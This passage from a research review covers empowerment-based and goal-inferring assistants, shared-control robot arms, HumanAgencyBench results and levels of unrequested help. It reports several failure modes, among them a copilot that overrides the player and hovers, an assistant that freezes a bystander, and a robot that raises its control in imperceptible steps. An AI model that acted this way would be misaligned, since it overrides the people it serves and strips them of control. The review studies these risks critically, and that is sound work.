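When the robot had a short, correct list of possible goals, goal inference was as reliable as empowerment and faster. When the list was wrong or very long, the robot sometimes pushed a block onto the goal square. The person then waited beside the block, so the robot learned nothing more and the two stayed stuck. Du and colleagues note that the robot would have moved the block if it had switched to empowerment at that point. A better model of the person might also have led the robot to move it, since someone who wanted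 another square would have walked away.

They then tested the idea with 20 people in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. A copilot program could change the player's commands. It received a reward for landing in the right place but wasn't given the flags' position, so it had to rely on the player's last 20 commands. One version also received an empowerment bonus. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during play, so the bonus used a rough substitute, the spread of the lander's final positions across ten random continuations.

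People landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). They also rated their control over the lander higher, at 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the copilot with the bonus steadied the lander but left them less control over the side thrusters. Both copilots also had landing as a goal, so the study supports adding empowerment to a goal-directed objective rather than using empowerment alone.

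When Du and colleagues set c too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a hovering lander can still reach many places and a landed one can't reach any. The same problem arises at the block table, where laying the long block across the supports finishes the bridge but uses up the block. A robot that optimized only for the person's options would therefore favor leaving the bridge unfinished.

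### Estimating another agent's choices

To calculate empowerment, the robot needs to know which actions the person could take and what each would lead to. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn just from watching how the situation changes. They proposed three estimates of how much choice the other agent, which they call the leader, has:

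- Discrete choice is the simple count of reachable states.
- Entropic choice is the uncertainty, or entropy, of where the leader will be after n steps, given what the helper does.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

The helper maximizes one of these measures of the leader's choice over time. In one test, a door separates the leader from an apple, and the door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The helper gains nothing from the apple, but standing on the switch gives the leader more places to go. Franzmeyer and colleagues report that across three environments, such helpers did about as well as agents trained to cooperate on the task itself, and sometimes better. They also found cases where maximizing the leader's choice led to worse behavior, and they tested the helpers only with leaders that were programs.

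These estimates are easier to compute than empowerment, but entropy also counts accidents as choice. In the corridor with faulty wiring, where each button opens its own door only seven times in ten, a person who presses all four buttons equally often has 2 bits of entropic choice but only 0.64 bits of empowerment. Entropic choice excludes randomness from the helper's own actions, but not from the wiring.

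Vivek Myers and colleagues returned to the person's actions in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, because AvE's random sampling worked poorly in larger environments. Their method trains neural networks to recognize which future states tend to follow which situations. One network takes the person's current action into account and another ignores it. The helper's reward is the difference between them:

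reward = log P(future state | situation, person's action) − log P(future state | situation)

If a person presses four working buttons equally often, learning that they pressed the kitchen button raises the probability that the kitchen door opens from ¼ to 1, and the helper gets a reward of 2 bits. If the buttons open doors at random, the probability stays at ¼ and the helper gets no reward. Averaged over time, this reward estimates effective empowerment.

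On Du and colleagues' grid with two blocks, the new method did as well as AvE, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, and AvE did worse than a helper that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also paired each helper with a program that imitated human players in three Overcooked kitchens, where the pair earned these rewards:

| Kitchen | New method | Inferring the reward | AvE | Random helper |
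|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In Coordination Ring, the helper waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. By following the partner's lead, the helper gave the partner's choice more effect. The comparison is only weak evidence against goal inference in general, because the version tested here was hardly better than a random helper in two kitchens and far worse in the third.

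Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment and what people want:

average reward ≥ (e/β) · √(effective empowerment)

Here e is about 2.72 and β is the rationality parameter from the softmax rule. Raising effective empowerment therefore raises a lower bound on the person's reward. The proof assumes that the helper looks far enough ahead, that every state can eventually be reached, and that people's rewards are spread evenly over all states.

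The last condition rarely holds, and without it the objective can reward the robot for removing the option the person most wants. Suppose the kitchen is worth 3 units more to the person than any of the other three rooms, and they choose by softmax with β = 1. They press the kitchen button 87% of the time, so the entropy of their choices is 0.76 bits. If the robot disables that button, they pick evenly among the other three, and the entropy rises to 1.58 bits. Effective empowerment, entropic choice and immediate choice all rise too. Discrete choice, which just counts rooms, correctly falls from four to three.

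Even a measure without this flaw would conflict with some things people want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have fewer places to go on vacation after having a child. Nobody would want an assistant that discouraged them from having the child for that reason.

### Where a coding assistant should stop

A coding assistant's long suggestion may begin well and then commit the programmer to a design they didn't want. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses empowerment to decide where a suggestion should end. Its method, Empower, is based on the idea that typing easily predicted code gives the programmer little influence over the program. The assistant should therefore write that code and let the programmer take over at the first real decision.

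To find that point, a language model reads finished programs and calculates how likely each continuation was. From a random place in a program, the method selects the longest continuation of i tokens (words or parts of words) that satisfies:

−log₂ P(next i tokens | text so far) < η

The whole continuation must therefore have a probability above 2^(−η). Suppose the model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50. The running product is 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.42. With η = 0.32 the cutoff is 0.80, so the method selects three tokens and leaves the fourth to the programmer. The assistant then trains on thousands of such examples and learns to stop in similar places. The scoring model has no access to the problem the program is meant to solve, so it gives higher probabilities to text that would be likely in many different programs.

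A token's unpredictability is only loosely connected to empowerment, because it is an upper limit on how much the token can affect the rest of the program. The programmer loses almost nothing by letting the assistant write a predictable token, but an unpredictable token may not matter either. As with the lamp in the corridor, even an exact calculation would count the choice of a variable name as influence, because the name is hard to guess and recurs throughout the code, although the program would run the same under any name.

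Ellis and colleagues tested Empower on 554 competition problems, with language models playing the programmer. The simulated programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion and then added some code of its own. One baseline, SFT-20, was trained on the same programs but always to continue for 20 tokens. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | SFT-20 | Best baseline |
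|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 17.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 10.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 10.1 |

The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a trained baseline, but only the second row of the table comes close. The improvement over SFT-20 averages 107% across all six rows, and the improvement over the best baseline ranges from 10% to 151%. Empower still came first in every row. The table has no row for the simulated programmer working alone, so some of the difference could come from the baselines misleading the programmer.

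Eighteen people then tried Empower and another assistant without knowing which was which. This time the other assistant was the untrained model with suggestions capped at 20 tokens. Each person worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes and then on the same problem for 15 minutes with each assistant.

| | Empower | Untrained, capped |
|---|---|---|
| People who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
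| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The differences in enjoyment, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. People seem to prefer an assistant that suggests less and stops sooner, although they still rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from either one. Empower's suggestions were about half as long, so the study can't separate the effect of stopping at decisions from the effect of shorter suggestions. Ellis and colleagues also set η = 4 because people in a pilot study liked it. This setting lets a continuation run until its probability falls to one in sixteen, so the assistant stopped much later than the one in the simulations.

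### How chat assistants score

A chat assistant affects what people do mostly through what it tells them, and nobody can count the states a person could reach after a conversation. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) test for behavior they expect to support a user's agency, which they define as the capacity to shape one's future willfully by acting. A language model wrote 500 requests for each of six behaviors. Another model scored each reply by starting at ten and deducting points for each fault on a list.

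| Behavior | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Ranks something odd, such as palindromes, above money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39% |
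| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33% |

For example, a statistics student asked for help working out why a measure of fit kept falling, without having the answer explained directly. An assistant that asked guiding questions and suggested a small experiment scored ten points, while one that explained the answer scored zero.

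Scores changed a lot between model versions, which the averages don't show. Twelve of the older models scored under 10% on clarifying questions, while the four newest scored between 62% and 81%. On social boundaries, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models reached about 90%, but the Claude 4 models fell to between 12% and 24%. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at leaving the user's values alone. The latest published scores cover 25 models, the newest of which are GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025. Because the scores changed so much between versions, they are a poor guide to the assistants people use now.

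Not everyone would agree that these behaviors support agency. Sturgeon and colleagues note that an experienced user may prefer a quick answer to a clarifying question, and they advise against training models to raise the scores. When 468 people rated some of the replies, the scoring model's ratings matched their average moderately well, but the people agreed much less with one another. The tests also use single exchanges with simulated users, so they don't show whether the help makes anyone more capable.

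*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks at real conversations instead. It counts a conversation as disempowering if, for instance, the assistant leads someone to believe that a forest with endangered species is degraded scrubland, or pressures them into putting economic needs above protecting it. The person can still do everything they could before, so the measures based on counting options would all miss this harm unless they included a model of the person's beliefs, as capability-based power did for the rewired buttons.

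### When helping one person costs another

All of these assistants serve one person, but other people often share the space. Yang and colleagues tested how often helping one person disempowers a bystander. To measure disempowerment, they compared the bystander's effective empowerment over a whole episode with a trained assistant and with one that acts at random.

They also proved a condition under which this must happen. Call a move a trade-off if it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's. The bystander loses overall if the trained assistant's extra trade-off moves, compared with the random assistant's, harm the bystander more than the trained assistant's other behavior helps. Suppose the trained assistant makes six extra trade-off moves, each costing the bystander at least 0.5 bits, and the bystander gains at most 2 bits elsewhere. The bystander then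 ends up at least 1 bit worse off. The condition is little more than adding up gains and losses, and a designer can't use it to predict which rooms or tasks will cause trouble. But it shows that the harm depends on which moves the assistant chooses as well as on the layout.

Yang and colleagues then generated 400 small grids with walls and boxes, in which a simulated user and bystander walked to one goal after another. They gave the assistant different abilities and trained it either to maximize the user's empowerment or to get the user to their goal. The table shows the share of grids in which the bystander lost influence.

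| What the assistant can do | Maximizing empowerment | Pursuing the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The paper's headline range of 27% to 96% therefore combines two objectives. When the assistant's objective was empowerment, the range was 27% to 56%. The definition counts any loss, however small, and an assistant that raised and lowered the bystander's empowerment equally often would score 50%. The figures in the first column show that the harm is common, but not that empowering one person usually disempowers another.

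The two objectives gave similar results when the assistant could only move nearby boxes, but very different results when it could do more. With the power to freeze, the goal-directed assistant repeatedly stopped the bystander from moving near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so the empowerment assistant had less to gain from freezing the bystander. This advantage comes from how the researchers did the calculation and might disappear with another method. According to the paper's appendix, the goal-directed assistant could see the user's goal. If so, it didn't have to guess the goal, and better inference wouldn't prevent its harm to bystanders.

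Pursuing empowerment also harmed the bystander. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes stopped on the bystander's goal and stayed there. In other grids, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant never freed them. This counts as disempowerment under the definition because an assistant moving at random would sometimes have freed them.

To protect the bystander, the assistant can maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this in 106 grids where the ordinary objective had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Maximizing the sum also allows the assistant to take 2 bits of empowerment from the bystander if the user gains 3. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes a total that gives extra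 weight to whoever has the least empowerment. That would make such a trade much harder to justify, but Yang and colleagues tested only the equal sum.

### Inferring the goal or protecting options

Goal inference is the better choice when the goal is clear, because an assistant that knows someone wants the kitchen doesn't need to open the other doors. On Du and colleagues' grid, goal inference succeeded every time when it had a short, correct list of possible goals. It also took fewer steps than empowerment, about half as many when the person was trapped in the center.

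The same experiment favors empowerment when the goal is ambiguous or missing from the list. But it compared empowerment with a simple assistant that could move a block onto the goal and never recover. AssistanceZero handled an enormous number of possible houses by acting only where it was fairly sure, and other robots ask a question when they are stuck. No study in this section compares an empowering assistant with either kind. The grid comparison also used a simulated person. People controlled a machine only in the Lunar Lander study, where both copilots had the same goal-directed reward.

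The evidence is weakest for goals that change partway through a task. In the grid experiment the goal stayed the same, and in Yang and colleagues' grids a new goal appeared only after the person had reached the last one. Protecting options ought to help when goals change mid-task, as it did in the block-table calculation where the person might switch structures. A useful experiment would vary how often people change their minds and how hard the robot's moves are to undo.

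A robot could combine the two approaches by scoring each move by the chance that the person gets what the robot thinks they want, plus c points for each bit of choice the move leaves them. In the earlier block-table example, a tower was certain if the robot used the long block, and either structure had a 0.9 chance if it didn't. If a choice between two structures counts as 1 bit and a single structure as 0, then with c = 0.07, leaving the block scores 0.97. The robot therefore uses the block only if it is more than 97% sure that the person wants a tower. At 95% it waits, then uses the block if the person says "tower".

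With c = 0.2, leaving the block would score 1.10, and the robot would hold it back even after the person had asked for a tower, much like the copilot that wouldn't land. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that empowerment or capability-based power is a safe objective by itself. The robot could avoid the copilot's mistake by dropping the bonus for an option once the person has knowingly given it up. It would then keep the bridge possible in case it had misjudged what the person wanted, but would stop doing so once the person decided to build a tower.

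## How people experience shared control and unrequested help

A person can feel controlled even when every option is still open to them. Suppose someone uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a cup, and the robot keeps bending the arm's path to shorten it. The person can still pick up anything on the table, but the arm never moves quite the way they push the stick. By contrast, someone who tells a robot to water the plants and then leaves the house probably doesn't mind that the robot chooses which plant to water first.

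One explanation is the comparator model, a leading theory of the sense of agency. It holds that people compare the result they expected from an action with the result they see, and feel less in control when they notice a mismatch. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) applies the model to robot arms. The person at the joystick makes this comparison constantly, while the person who has gone out isn't moving anything and so has nothing to compare. Empowerment and similar measures don't capture this difference because they depend on what a person could bring about, not on whether each movement turns out as intended.

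### Giving an instruction

The person who went out may still regard the watering as their own doing. Psychologists distinguish the feeling of agency, an immediate sense of having caused something, from the judgment of agency, which people form afterwards by reflecting on what happened. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) measured both in an online game with 50 people. Players moved a ghost left or right to collect points. In some rounds they chose the direction with an arrow key, the computer spoke it aloud, and the ghost moved that way. In others they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

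Didion and colleagues measured the feeling using intentional binding, in which people who cause something on purpose tend to perceive their action and its result as closer together in time than they were. After adjustment for the true length of the gap, players judged the time between their keypress and the computer's voice to be about 42 milliseconds too short. They didn't underestimate the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement, even when they had chosen the direction. But when asked to what extent they had caused the ghost's movement, players mostly took credit if they had chosen the direction and mostly didn't if the computer had.

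A specific instruction may therefore be enough for people to regard a result as theirs, even if they don't feel they are producing it. The lack of binding is hard to interpret, though, because neither the voice nor the ghost's movement was the player's own action. Players who could choose picked the winning direction more than 99% of the time, so the experiment also doesn't show whether they would have taken responsibility for a bad result.

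### From a command to a movement

In shared control, also called shared autonomy, the person gives commands throughout the task, so they have many chances to notice a mismatch. Each movement of the arm comes about in four steps:

1. The person pushes the joystick, which gives a command u_H with a direction and a speed.
2. The robot treats the command as evidence, updates its belief about the goal, and works out the command u_R that would take the arm to the likeliest goal.
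3. An arbitration rule sets α, the robot's share of control, between 0 (the person alone) and 1 (the robot alone). Many systems raise α as the robot grows more confident about the goal.
4. The arm carries out a blend of the two commands:

u = (1 − α) · u_H + α · u_R

The person sees how the arm moves, and their next push may be a correction.

Suppose a cup is ahead on the left and a bottle on the right. The person wants the cup but first has to steer right to get around a jar. The robot starts with even odds, and each push to the right is three times as likely from someone who wants the bottle. After three such pushes, the robot estimates a 0.96 probability that the person wants the bottle. The person then clears the jar and starts pushing left, and each push to the left is three times as likely from someone who wants the cup.

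Let α = 2p − 1, where p is the probability the robot assigns to the more likely goal. The robot then gives no help when the two goals are equally probable and takes over completely when it is certain of one. Both commands move the arm forward at the same speed, but the person's also moves it left at 6 cm/s, while the robot's moves it right at 6 cm/s as long as the robot assigns the bottle the higher probability.

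| Pushes to the left so far | Belief in the bottle | α | Sideways motion of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 3.6 cm/s to the right |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | None |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 6 cm/s to the left |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 6 cm/s to the left |

On the first push, the person contributes 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 cm/s to the left and the robot 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 cm/s to the right. The arm moves away from the cup as the person starts steering towards it, and they might well think the joystick is broken, even though the cup was within reach the whole time. If the designer had capped α at 0.4, the arm would have moved left at once, though slowly, but the robot would also have helped less whenever it was right.

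Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, describe other ways to share control besides blending. Some systems hand control back and forth at set points. Others split the movement, so that the person positions the gripper while the robot turns it. Both approaches keep the person and the robot from competing for control of the same motion. Farhadi and colleagues warn that people become frustrated and lose trust when a system often overrides them without a clear reason.

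### Faster help that people did not always prefer

In 2013, Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa presented blending as a general method called policy blending. In their user study, according to Collier and colleagues, how much people liked strong assistance seemed to depend on how accurately the robot predicted the goal and how complex they found the task. In 2018, Shervin Javdani and colleagues described an alternative called hindsight optimization, which picks the movement with the lowest expected cost across all the possible goals, as if the robot were about to learn which one is right. In the cup example, the blending rule gives no help when both goals are equally likely, but hindsight optimization would already help move the arm forward because both objects lie ahead.

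Collier and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people don't always prefer the help that makes a task faster or easier, although designers often assumed they would. In one study, people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive arm over three weeks, either steering it themselves or letting it work autonomously. Autonomous control took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. In another study, people who could adjust the arbitration rule chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after trying it.

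Collier and colleagues then had 24 people steer a robot arm to grasp a small can, with α set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Participants rated four statements about their control, such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw." As α rose, the arm's path got shorter, but ratings on all four statements fell. People felt less in control even though the robot always had the correct goal and the arm moved only while they were using the joystick, so they could stop it at any moment. On some trials with high α, however, the path was close to the shortest possible and the agency score was still above neutral.

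Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could estimate a person's immediate feeling of agency during a task by measuring the angle between the person's command and the arm's motion. If the arm in the cup example moves forward at 8 cm/s, the angle is 61 degrees on the first push to the left, 37 on the second and zero after that. In the experiment, larger average angles went with lower agency scores. They limit the proposal to the immediate feeling because the angle doesn't measure what people conclude afterwards.

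In the study's second part, the same people could set the level of assistance, α, themselves with a dial. Over 192 trials, the average setting was near 0.5 in 54%, near 1 in 20% and at 0 in 5%. The dial started each trial at 0.5, which may partly explain the first figure and makes the other two more informative. People turned the assistance nearly all the way up about four times as often as they turned it off, even though they had felt least in control with strong assistance, so a low sense of agency doesn't by itself show that someone wants more control.

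### Showing the person what the robot has inferred

When a robot helps someone reach for a cup, the person can't tell if it has guessed that they want the bottle instead. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested what happens when the robot shows its guess. Twenty-five people steered a robot arm to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling from a cluttered table. A screen either drew a box around the object the robot took to be the target or showed every candidate with a confidence score. Two other versions gave the same information by voice. People also did both tasks with the same assistance but no display, and with no assistance.

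With all four displays, the robot inferred the right goal for a significantly larger share of the time, and its inferred goal changed less often. The inference software was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from how people steered. For example, someone who wants the cup but sees a box around the bottle can immediately push firmly towards the cup. Showing the full list of probabilities gave no significant advantage over showing the single box.

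Trust was harder to raise. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the single box increased it, and only in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. About half the participants liked the full display best for shelving, but for sorting about half preferred the single box and only 16% preferred the full display. One or two of the 25 participants preferred steering without assistance. The result with spinal cord patients was very different, but these participants came from a university campus and used the arm for little over an hour. People who depend on a robot arm every day may care more about steering it themselves.

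### What is at stake

In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang and colleagues also asked participants which of the four household robots they would want for particular tasks. Their model puts the sense of agency, on a five-point scale, at 3.4 for a robot that the user steers remotely, 2.5 for one that the user has taught, 1.5 for a fully autonomous one and 1.4 for one that a stranger operates. If the user trusts the operator, the last figure rises to 2.6. People's preferences didn't simply follow these numbers:

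- For watering plants and fetching the mail, people most often preferred the autonomous robot or the one they had taught.
- For feeding the dog and playing a board game with an ill mother, most wanted to steer the robot themselves. Some would rather have a human stranger operate it than let it act alone, because they wanted a person involved.
- For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching prescribed medicine, people overwhelmingly ranked steering it themselves first and the fully autonomous robot last.

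People readily gave up control when little could go wrong. They wanted to be more involved when a robot was helping than when a human was. But a few ranked remote control lower because they doubted their ability to steer. A person may therefore want to be in charge of a task without wanting to perform it.

These participants were imagining robots of their own, but in a nursing home other people also have a say. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, interviewed 23 residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders about a planned robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk them there. Everyone agreed that the robot should eventually accept a resident's refusal to go. But every group except the residents wanted it to try persuasion first, because they regarded getting people to therapy as part of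 caring for them.

They agreed less about the way back. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone, while a caregiver argued that residents who can't judge the danger should not, and that safety comes first. Zhong and Schmiedel urge designers to look for arrangements that protect both safety and independence. The study had only five residents, too few to show how common either view is. Still, the disagreement shows that a robot in such a home can't decide how much to help by modeling only the resident, since staff are responsible for what happens in the corridor.

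### Levels of help

Much of the disagreement in the nursing home concerns help that nobody requested. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) classifies help by how far it departs from what the person delegated. In closed delegation the person specifies every action, and in open delegation they specify only a result and leave the method to the helper. The person may also check the result themselves, have the helper or a third party check it, or leave it unchecked.

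The helper can do what the person asked or something else. *Redefining User Expectations* (Cantucci, Falcone and Marini, 2024) also covers help that does less than the person requested. Suppose a person building a bridge says, "Put the red cube next to mine."

| Level | What the robot does | What it has to model |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Puts the red cube there | What the request means |
| Sub help | Hands over the red cube for the person to place | The parts of the task, and which of them the person can do or wants to do |
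| Over help | Places the cube, then lays the long block across | The larger goal and the person's plan for reaching it |
| Critical help | Places a blue cube because the red one is chipped | The purpose of the request, and which details matter to the person |
| Hyper-critical help | Puts the blocks away because the person is about to miss a train | Interests that the person has not mentioned, and how they would rank them |

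A robot can also combine critical help with doing more or less than the person asked. Each departure from the literal request depends on a guess that could be wrong. The robot has to be right about the bridge to give over help, while hyper-critical help depends on the person caring more about the train than the bridge and having forgotten the time.

Even a correct guess about a person's goal can lead to conflict. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that a helper who changes one part of a plan without reconsidering the rest may ruin it or waste effort. If the person was saving the blue cube for the top of the bridge, the robot has solved one problem but caused another. The person may also object that the robot had no right to decide. Usually they will welcome the initiative, since people often expect a good helper to use some judgment. But the robot also needs to know whether this person has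 given it that freedom, which it can't tell from their goal alone.

### The museum guide

Cantucci and Falcone built this theory into Nao, a small humanoid robot that acted as a museum guide. Their *Collaborative Autonomy* (2022) describes software that expands or restricts the task according to the goals and beliefs the robot attributes to the visitor. *Autonomous Critical Help by a Robotic Assistant* (2022) adds a model for changing a request to meet needs that the visitor could not assess. Both papers report pilots with 26 people.

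The larger experiment of Cantucci and colleagues compared literal with critical help. Nao asked visitors which artistic periods they liked most and least, how much detail they wanted, and how many other people they would tolerate in a room. It then chose a virtual tour. With literal help it kept to the request, and with critical help it modified the request while trying to serve the same purpose. Each visitor took one tour of each kind, starting with one that the robot picked at random, and rated each tour afterwards. *Redefining User Expectations* gives these averages for 84 ratings of each kind of help:

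| | Literal help | Critical help |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the tour (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.52 |
| Satisfaction with the robot's choice (1 to 5) | 3.82 | 3.48 |
| Surprise (−5 to 5, with positive values for pleasant surprise) | 3.25 | 3.49 |

Visitors were happier with the tour when the robot departed from their request, but less happy with the robot. Both differences were modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. The wording of the question about the robot probably explains part of the drop, because it asked people to compare the robot's choice with the tastes they had stated. A robot that overrides those tastes will tend to score lower on that question, however good the tour is. The experiment also didn't test a robot that proposed the other tour and let the visitor decide, which might have improved the tour without lowering the robot's rating.

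### Inferring how much control a person wants

A person working with a robot may want to choose the goal, choose the method, do the work or check the result, and may want any of these without the others. A museum visitor might insist on picking the period but gladly leave the route to the robot. Someone preparing a snack for an allergic child might let the robot do the cutting but want to check every ingredient. The robot therefore has to estimate each of these wishes separately and revise the estimates when the task changes.

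A robot can judge how much control a person wants partly from how precisely they word a request, since "put the red cube next to mine" leaves the robot less to decide than "help me with the bridge". Corrections are also evidence, but they are ambiguous. If a person pushes against the arm and then heads for a different object, the robot had the wrong goal, but if they continue to the same object by their own route, the robot had the right goal and the person wanted to steer. A robot that treats every correction as evidence about the goal will never learn that the person wants to steer, and will keep altering their path.

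Inaction and refusals are harder to interpret. In two-thirds of the trials with Collier and colleagues' dial, people didn't change the setting during the task, perhaps only because they were busy with the joystick. A resident in Zhong and Schmiedel's study said they would walk back alone to avoid burdening the robot too much. A robot might mistake this for a wish for independence, but it could ask the resident why.

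No fixed level of assistance can suit all these situations. With α fixed at 0.5, the arm in the cup example would head straight between the two objects while the robot favored the bottle. If the robot had the right goal and the person had an unsteady hand, the same setting would remove only half of the unwanted movement. People who are happy to let a robot water the plants alone don't want it making the allergic child's snack alone, and a level that suits the snack would make watering the plants tedious.

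A robot that adjusts its level has to do so openly. *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (2026) identifies timing, predictability and alignment as critical to whether people feel in control, and drivers found BAIT's car harder to anticipate when it switched modes. Raising α in very small steps to avoid surprising people would take control from them without their knowledge, since most of Collier and colleagues' participants couldn't tell apart two levels that differed by 0.1. People would then have no reason to object until they tried to do something the robot didn't expect.

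The robot also can't assume that help is harmless just because the person likes it. Zhong and Schmiedel give the example of a resident who appreciates a robot's help with the light but gradually becomes less independent by relying on it for such simple tasks. The resident may never feel controlled, so the robot has to keep track of what they can still do as well as how much help they want.

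## Representing the partner and combining the models in one decision

The robot at the block table now has to estimate what the person wants, how they work, how they will respond, what they can still build and how much help they want. Its designer has to decide how to represent these estimates and how to weigh them against each other. Researchers have tried several representations, and a robot can use more than one.

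| Representation | What it can express | What it needs | Computing cost | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical model | Goals, plans and reasons for dropping them | Hand-written rules about the task | Rises steeply with detail | Treats a likely guess as a fact |
| Plan tree with the person's knowledge | What the person has seen, and what they think the robot did meanwhile | Both partners' task steps, and rules about what is visible | Exponential in the robot's unseen actions | Misjudges what the person noticed |
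| Outcome matrix | How each partner's payoff depends on both partners' choices | Each partner's payoff after every encounter | Very low | Leaves out time, beliefs and hidden goals |
| Probabilistic latent variables | How likely each goal, strategy or belief is | A list of possible values, and the behavior expected under each | Multiplies with every variable | Becomes sure of a wrong value if the right one isn't listed |
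| Learned embedding | Patterns of behavior that nobody named in advance | Many recorded or simulated interactions | High in training, low in use | Picks up skill or habit instead of intention |
| Language model | Almost anything people can put into words | A description of the situation | High for each prediction | Gives plausible predictions of unknown accuracy |

### Logical models of intention

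*Towards a Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gomez, Sridharan and Riley, 2019) describes rules for intention in robots that fetch and move objects. An intention is represented as an "activity" with a name, a goal and a plan. The robot carries out an intended action as soon as it can, and it keeps a goal that it hasn't yet achieved. At each step it checks whether the rest of the plan would still reach the goal. If so, it takes the next action; otherwise, it marks the activity as futile, stops it and makes a new plan.

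Suppose a robot has to bring two books to a library, and someone moves the second book there while the robot is carrying the first. An ordinary planner that monitors only the current action sends the robot back for a book that has already arrived. Gomez and colleagues' robot sees the book and stops. If someone instead removes the first book while the robot is fetching the second, the ordinary planner finishes its list of actions and wrongly reports success.

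The robot with the theory of intentions succeeded in every simulated trial across five such scenarios, with about 800 pairs of trials for each. The ordinary planner succeeded in 74% of all trials, but in none where a delivered book disappeared. The extra checks roughly doubled planning time when nothing unexpected happened.

These are the robot's own intentions, however. Gomez and colleagues don't model other people explicitly, and a person enters only as a possible explanation for something unexpected. The robot first considers whether the object is an exception to a general rule, such as a cookbook that belongs in the kitchen, and considers that somebody moved it only if no exception explains what it sees. That order makes sense in an office where people rarely interfere. At the block table it should be reversed, because the partner's moves are the robot's best evidence.

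*Coordination in human robot teams using mental modeling* represents the partner's beliefs and intentions as logical statements, turns them into a planning problem, and solves it to predict the partner's plan. If the person intends to build a bridge and believes the long block is in a drawer, the predicted plan starts with a walk to the drawer, even if the robot can see the block on the table. A designer can read and check such a prediction. But the method assumes a complete model of the task, and it predicts a single plan without estimating how likely the person is to do something else.

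### What the partner knows

A person may also be wrong about what the robot has done. *Some essential skills and their combination in an architecture* (Devin, Milliez and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that keeps a separate list of facts for each person, which it updates by estimating what that person can perceive. It also estimates whether the person knows the current plan and which steps are finished. *An Implemented Theory of Mind to Improve Human-Robot Shared Plans Execution* (Devin and Alami, 2016) describes a robot that used such estimates while carrying out a plan with a person. The robot spoke up about a mistaken belief only when it was likely to disrupt the work, so the person did not have to listen to constant updates.

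That robot could correct a misunderstanding but had not planned ahead to avoid it. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022) moved the reasoning into the planning stage. Their planner works out steps for both partners and models what each will be able to observe. Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024), in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions*, extended the model to include the person's guesses about what the robot did while the person was away.

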